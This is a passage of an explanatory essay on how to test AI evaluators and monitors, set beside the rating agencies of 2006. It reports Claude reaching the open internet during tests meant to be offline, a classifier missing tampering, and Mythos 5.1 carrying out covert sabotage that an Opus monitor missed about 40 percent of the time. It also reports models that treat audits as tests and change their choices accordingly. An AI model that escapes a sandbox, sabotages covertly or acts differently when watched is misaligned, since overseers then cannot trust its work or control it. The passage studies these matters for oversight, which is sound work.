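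Known incidents can serve the same purpose as planted faults. After four incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious. This is weak evidence that the search was reliable, since an evaluator that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so finding them is little evidence that Claude would catch incidents that look different. An AI classifier did miss several cases of tampering in the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, which METR's investigators found when they searched those transcripts.

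The tests in which Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task are a tougher version of planting faults, because the model tries to hide them. In one set of realistic software tasks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, monitored everything Mythos 5.1 did and wrote. In the setting where it was hardest to catch, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task in about half of its attempts and did so undetected in about 22 percent. The monitor therefore missed roughly 40 percent of the completed sabotage. Anthropic had chosen the prompts to produce a bad result, so ordinary use should be less risky. Still, the tests measured how often an AI evaluator failed under pressure, and investors in 2006 had no comparable measurement for rating agencies.

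Planted faults can also show whether a second evaluator is worth having. Suppose two evaluators examine the same 1,000 faults and each misses 10 percent. Their errors are nearly independent if only about 10 faults get past both of them, but if the number is close to 100, they are missing mostly the same faults.

However, a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of Claude models' internal workings during Anthropic's audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a real choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the behavior changed. These figures concern models under assessment, but a model acting as evaluator could likewise be more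 careful with faults that look planted. Mixing a few realistic planted faults into its everyday work would make them harder to recognize.

Other people can also rerun an AI evaluation, whereas they can't rerun a rating committee's meeting. They can give the same model the same transcripts with different instructions, change the name of the supposed author, or substitute another company's model. But they need access. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some of the main results depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. The full transcripts behind METR's investigation came from inside OpenAI, so a second team would need OpenAI's permission to repeat the analysis. Money would be less of an obstacle. At the rate METR spent its credits, analyzing a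 random tenth of the transcripts with another model would cost about $40,000.
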